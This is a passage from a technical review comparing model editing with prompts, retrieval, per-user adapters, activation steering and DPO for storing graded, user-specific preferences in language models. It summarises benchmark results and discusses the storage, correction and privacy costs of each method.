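Editing raised the share of exact answers by 7.5 percentage points, but the average distance hardly changed. Either the remaining errors were larger than before, or the gains came mostly on common answers. The prompts slightly increased the distance, so editing still did better on this measure, but its advantage over the full prompt was not statistically significant (paired test, p = 0.07).

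PALETTE provides rougher evidence that a trait's strength is hard to set. For "thinking" in Qwen, 4 edits produced a score of 51.5%, 8 produced 59.4%, 12 produced 62.0% and 16 produced 60.1%. More edits strengthened the trait up to a point, but a developer could not get a chosen score, such as 80%, by adjusting the number of edits.

These studies mostly don't test the argument about context. PALETTE and the survey edits both put most of the question before the subject, so the key can reflect it, and their successes show that this workaround is practical. None of the studies tests whether an edited model can give one answer for dinner with friends and another for dinner with grandparents.

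An edit changes the model for everyone who uses it, so two users with conflicting tastes need separate copies. Huang, Chen and Yen give every respondent an edited copy and name the cost of maintaining those copies as an open problem. PALETTE changes the model's personality for all users. Edits can also confuse the user's tastes with the model's. In UPQA's cycling record, eight of the nine questions in the cluster ask about "your" favourite activities and only one asks about "my" hobby, so the edit teaches the model that cycling is its own pastime as well as the user's. The test would not detect this confusion.

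There is least evidence on how far edits spread, and the limited evidence supports the concern that they spread too far. Opinion edits spread unpredictably within a topic, and the moral edits by Huang, Tan and colleagues affected unedited scenarios. UPQA tests whether an edited model recalls a preference for hiking when it should, but it has no questions where hiking should not come up.

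## What holds graded and user-specific preferences better than an edited fact?

Edits can store a hobby or a survey answer, but the usual editing objective doesn't let a developer choose how strong the preference should be. Two users with different tastes also need two sets of weights. Developers can instead personalise a model by putting the preference in the prompt, training a small adapter for each user, adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs, or training the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

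A method for storing preferences should express degree (Alice usually wants Thai food) and respond to context (she doesn't want it when she eats with her grandparents). It should also keep Alice's preferences from affecting Bob's answers and let her correct or delete them later. Most entries in the table are inferences from how each method works, because experiments have tested only some of them.

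| Method | Degree | Context | Separation between users | Correction and removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact edit | Only with a changed objective | Weak | Needs separate weights | Hard once edits overlap |
| Prompt or retrieved text | In words, which the model may not follow | Good | Good | Change or delete a line |
| Adapter per user | Learned from the user's history | Limited if one adapter serves every question | Good | Retrain, or delete the whole adapter |
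| Activation steering | Set by a coefficient | Weak with a fixed direction | Good | Change the coefficient |
| Preference optimisation | Only if the data contain repeated choices | Depends on the training data | None, unless the input identifies the user | Retrain |

### Preferences in the prompt

The simplest method stores each preference as text and places it before the user's question in the prompt. For users with long histories, a retrieval system adds only the stored passages that most resemble the question. Alice can write "usually Thai, but Italian with my grandparents", and the model processes that sentence together with her question. Bob's prompt doesn't contain it, so his answers stay the same.

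The weakness is that models often ignore what the user said earlier. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) measured this with PrefEval, the benchmark that Huang, Cui and colleagues later adapted for editing. It pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a question whose ordinary answer would probably go against that preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel tips for New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms, one stated outright and two implied in a dialogue, which makes 3,000 pairs.

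The researchers put up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, and had another language model judge the answers. They checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found that 5% were wrong. With no extra help, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five turns of conversation, and for most models it was below 10% after ten.

Adding a sentence that reminds the model to consider the user's preferences helped a lot over short distances. The table shows the percentage of restaurant questions answered in line with the preference.

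| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so the models still had to find it in the conversation. At ten turns, Gemini could evidently find it but didn't without the reminder. At 300 turns, only o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, could still find it. Huang, Cui and colleagues compared their edits with prompts that had no reminder, which may explain part of the advantage they found for editing.

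Retrieval was the best method for most models. On a multiple-choice version of the test, it kept accuracy at 78% and 74% in the two models that could take in about 103,000 tokens. These scores may be too high. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Natural Personalization* that models did much worse when they had to judge one option at a time. They suspect that models pick the option that differs from the rest, which requires no knowledge of the user. PrefEval's questions have the same weakness, because only one of the four options fits the preference.

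PrefEval tested models from 2024, but Guo and colleagues found the same problem in newer ones, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their benchmark has 100 invented users with 1,300 preferences and conversations of up to 247,000 tokens. Performance dropped significantly as the conversations grew longer and the preferences became less explicit. Models also had trouble inferring one preference from another, for example that a user who likes eco-friendly cosmetics would also like eco-friendly cleaning supplies.

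A preference stated in text is easy to correct. When Zhao and colleagues inserted a conflicting preference earlier in the conversation, as if the user had changed their mind, the models followed the later preference better than when it was the only one stated. The researchers suggest that mentioning several preferences draws more attention to all of them.

Training can also make a model better at using preferences in general. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80% of PrefEval's topics and tested it on the rest. The fine-tuned model beat retrieval on those unseen topics, and training with ten turns of unrelated conversation also helped it in 70-turn conversations. The weights hold a skill the model uses for every user, while each user's preferences stay in text.

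### A small adapter for each user

A service can also train a small add-on, or adapter, such as a LoRA, on each user's history and load it only when that user writes. One user's preferences then can't interfere with another's, and the training examples can teach a habit that is hard to put into words, such as a writing style.

*PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of Llama 2 7B on tasks from LaMP, a benchmark in which a model tags films, sorts news or writes titles as a particular person would. OPPU first trains the model on the task and then gives each user a private adapter. PerFit, the paper's own method, learns one shift of the hidden states for all users and another for each user. ROUGE-1 measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote.

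| Method | Film tagging, accuracy | News sorting, accuracy | Scholarly titles, ROUGE-1 | Rephrasing tweets, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four retrieved examples | – | – | 0.169 | 0.164 |
| One LoRA for all users | 0.478 | 0.787 | 0.476 | 0.527 |
| One LoRA per user | 0.528 | 0.591 | 0.489 | 0.398 |
| OPPU | 0.600 | 0.810 | 0.519 | 0.539 |
| PerFit | 0.630 | 0.818 | 0.521 | 0.525 |

Most of the gap between retrieval and the much stronger adapters has little to do with individual users. One LoRA trained on everyone's data reached 0.476 on scholarly titles, so most of the improvement came from learning what such titles look like. Training a separate LoRA for each user worked worse than the shared one on news and tweets, probably because one person's history has too few examples to teach the task. The test also favours trained methods because it used the roughly 100 people with the longest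 histories for each task.

Storage is the best-known drawback of per-user adapters. In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) count 4.19 million weights per user for OPPU and find that much of this storage is redundant. On four LaMP tasks, 32 directions learned from some users' adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the squared size of other users' adapters, compared with 0.78% for random directions.

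Their method, LINEUP, therefore shares nearly everything. It trains a common bank of weight changes, uses the user's history to choose some of them, and adjusts the mix for each question. It then adds a small correction to the hidden state h:

h′ = h + Vc,

where V is a matrix that all users share and c is a list of eight numbers fitted to one user. LINEUP scored best on all 12 measures across six tasks, and its error on product ratings was 11.4% lower than that of the strongest rival.

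*Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes a less extreme design, TAP-PER, which stores about 32,000 numbers per user. TAP-PER also has a shared part with about 205 million weights, so it needs less total storage than private adapters only when a service has more than about 50 users. At 1,000 users, it needs 5.7% as much.

Sui and colleagues also measured how much each of eight shared directions would help with each question a user asked. The pattern was more similar between two questions from one user than between questions from different users, but differences between one user's questions still accounted for 82.7% of the variation on film tagging and 61.3% on news sorting. An adapter that changes the weights in the same way for every question can't follow these differences directly, so LINEUP adjusts its mix for each question.

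### Steering the hidden states

ROME writes a vector into a weight matrix, and the model adds it wherever a key resembles the edited one. Activation steering leaves the weights alone and adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs:

h ← h + d·v.

The vector v represents a preference, such as luxury over budget. To find it, researchers run the model on examples of both kinds and calculate the direction that separates the hidden states. The coefficient d sets the preference's strength. A negative d pushes the model towards budget, and zero gives the original model. A service can share v between all users, store only d for each person, and remove a person's preference by setting their d to zero.

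Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Steerable Chatbots* on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion weights. They steered answers to 30 everyday questions along five scales, including cost and ambiance, and compared the answers with Yelp reviews from both ends of each scale. Within a range that differed between models, the expressed preference rose almost in proportion to d. Beyond that range, quality dropped sharply and the text began to degenerate.

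The coefficient therefore lets a developer adjust how strong a preference is, which ROME doesn't allow. But its units are arbitrary, so a developer who wants the model to suggest Thai food 60% of the time must first measure how often it does so at several values of d.

Fourteen people then rated their preferences before using chatbots built on the 9-billion-weight model. The table shows two correlations, where 1 is a perfect match. Bo and colleagues found that neither the learned setting nor the prompts alone significantly matched the participants' preferences.

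| How the chatbot set the strength | Strength and expressed preference | Participant's preference and expressed preference |
|---|---|---|
| Participant moves a slider | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Participant chooses between sample answers first | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Chatbot infers it from messages | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| No steering, prompts only | – | 0.11 |

The slider gives cleaner evidence than the 0.59. Steering can't explain the 0.59, which looks like the best result, because the steering strength in that version had almost no relation to the output. Participants probably corrected the chatbot through their messages. One person's setting ended up strongly on the budget side, and they then typed requests for designer gifts.

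The sample is small, and the prompt-only chatbot gave users no help in describing their tastes. Participants also didn't rate the steered versions significantly higher on satisfaction.

Steering has two further weaknesses. Bo and colleagues changed only one preference at a time because too much steering makes the model unstable, but real users have many preferences. The vector may also carry more than the intended preference. If the luxury examples are more formal than the budget ones, the model's tone may change too. *FleetPilot* (2026) warns that a contrast between examples need not isolate the user's preference, and that a larger coefficient need not produce a larger effect. Its system uses the user's history to choose a steering direction for each question, and also keeps retrieved text in the prompt. This could handle context better than one fixed vector.

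The coefficient can also change with use. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes an assistant that keeps directions and strengths for each user on five preference scales. When a user rejects or ignores a suggestion, the system increases the strength for the relevant scale. The changes are reversible, and the system doesn't need to keep a full conversation history or a copy of the model for each user.

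Some methods in this family have no adjustable strength. Chameleon, introduced in *Personalize Your LLM* (Zhang, Adila and colleagues, 2025), has a model describe a user from a few past examples, then write one set of answers that suits the user and one that is neutral. It finds a direction in the model's hidden states for each set. At chosen layers, it doubles the part of the state along the personal direction and removes the part along the neutral one, so it treats mild and strong preferences the same way.

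On film tagging with Mistral 7B, Chameleon reached 39.6% accuracy, compared with 19.8% for the unchanged model. It still reached 36.3% on new users when it used only other people's data. Results also improved as the number of pooled users increased to 100. Much of the gain therefore doesn't depend on who the user is, just as a single LoRA shared by all users accounted for much of the gain on scholarly titles.

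### Training on better and worse answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. For a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

where π is the probability from the model in training, π₀ is the probability from the model before training, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

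With repeated choices, this objective can represent how strong a preference is. Suppose Alice picks Thai food over Italian in two comparisons out of three, which matches her 60% and 30%. The loss is then lowest when training has multiplied the odds of Thai against Italian by 2^(1/β). If the model starts at even odds and β is 1, it ends at 2 to 1, which matches her choices. If β is 0.1, it ends at 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If the data contain only comparisons that Thai food won, the loss has no minimum, so training keeps pushing the odds up, much as ROME's search pushes a probability towards 100%.

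Pooling users' choices causes a different problem. If Bob picks Italian over Thai two times out of three, and his choices go into the same dataset as Alice's, each cuisine is chosen half the time. The loss is then lowest when training leaves the odds unchanged, so the model learns neither person's preference. Bo and colleagues note that current training makes models assume the preferences of an average user. Identifying the user in the prompt would let the model separate Alice's preferences from Bob's, if the training data include enough of each person's choices.

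Zhang, Adila and colleagues tested DPO for personalisation by giving it, Chameleon and the supervised fine-tuning method ALOE the same short time to adapt. Chameleon's gains were stable, while the performance of DPO and ALOE suffered because they could process only a few examples. The test shows that DPO is slow to adapt to a new user, but it does not measure how well DPO would do with more time.

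A method that learns from a pool of people can do much worse on users outside that pool. On film tagging with Flan-T5 XXL, a Google model, ALOE's accuracy was 33.3% for users in its training data and 10.9% for new users, while Chameleon's fell only from 42.0% to 39.0%. ALOE isn't DPO, so this comparison isn't evidence about preference pairs themselves.

DPO can also edit facts. *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) uses the new fact as the better answer and the model's current answer as the worse one. Ordinary DPO takes its pairs from a fixed dataset, but this method, KDPO, regenerates the model's current answer at regular intervals. The model generates each token of that answer given the preceding tokens of the new fact.

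In principle, KDPO stops pushing the model toward the new fact once the model's own answer is that fact, because the two answers in the pair are then identical and their terms in the loss cancel. That could make the edit less extreme than one that aims for 100% probability. But the "preference" in KDPO is still for a correct answer over an outdated one. It doesn't capture how often a person would choose each answer, or which person is asking.

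### Has anyone compared these methods with editing?

There seems to be no test that sets ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit beside prompts, steering, private adapters and DPO on the same graded, user-specific preferences. The existing comparisons each cover a part:

- Huang, Chen and Yen compared editing with retrieval and prompts on survey opinions, but didn't test adapters or steering.
- Huang, Cui and colleagues compared editors, including LoRA, with a plain prompt. They left out retrieval and steering.
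- *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares prompting, steering and fine-tuning on 50 behaviours, but not fact editing.
- The studies of PerFit, Chameleon and LINEUP compare various personalisation methods, again without a fact editor.

The closest evidence on graded preferences is still the test by Qiu and colleagues, which used a crowd's votes rather than one person's tastes. The case against using editing to store one person's graded preferences therefore rests mainly on how the editing methods work.

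### What separate edited weights would cost

A service could still give every user their own edits. MEMIT and AlphaEdit produce an update whose rank is at most the number of edited facts, so a server can store 200 edits to one layer of Llama 3.1 8B as 200 pairs of vectors, each pair with one vector of 4,096 entries and one of 14,336. The table estimates the storage at two bytes per number.

| Stored for each user | Numbers | Memory for one user | Memory for a million users |
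|---|---|---|---|
| Full edited copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 16,000 TB |
| 200 edits, per edited layer | 3.7 million | 7.4 MB | 7.4 TB |
| OPPU adapter | 4.19 million | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| TAP-PER prefix | 32,000 | 64 kB | 64 GB |
| LINEUP code | 8 | 16 bytes | 16 MB |

A large service cannot store a full copy of the model for each user, but the compact form of the edits takes about as much space per layer as a private adapter. LINEUP and TAP-PER also need their shared weights, and LINEUP uses the person's history to choose among its shared parts.

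Updating or removing edited preferences is harder than storing them. MEMIT calculates each batch of edits from weights that already contain the earlier batches. If Alice gives up hiking, the service can subtract the hiking edit, but the later edits were fitted with it in place and may now be slightly off. To be safe, the service can keep a list of her preferences and redo the edits from the original weights. But it would then be storing her preferences as text anyway, and could put that text into the prompt instead of editing the weights.

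Edited weights can reveal private information even though they are hard for a person to read. Someone who stole Alice's edits could learn about her, because methods such as EditScope can often recover an edit's target object from the weights. Steering coefficients reveal less, though a strong "budget" setting beside her name would still reveal something about her finances. Huang, Chen and Yen list update frequency, rollback, privacy and accumulated interference among the problems that their study of edited opinions leaves open.

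### Where an edit still has an advantage

Most of these problems disappear when a model serves one person, for example on that person's own phone, because there are no other users to affect and one set of weights is enough. An edit then suits information that is short, stable and categorical, such as the owner's home town or the name of her dog. The edit takes up no room in the prompt and doesn't fade in a long conversation.

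Fine-tuning is safer than ROME even here, since ROME's edits often fail when a user rewords the question. For a peanut allergy, a line in every prompt is still worth the few extra tokens, because one bad restaurant tip could be dangerous. A developer can also combine fine-tuning with the prompt line, and in the opinion study using both worked better than either alone.
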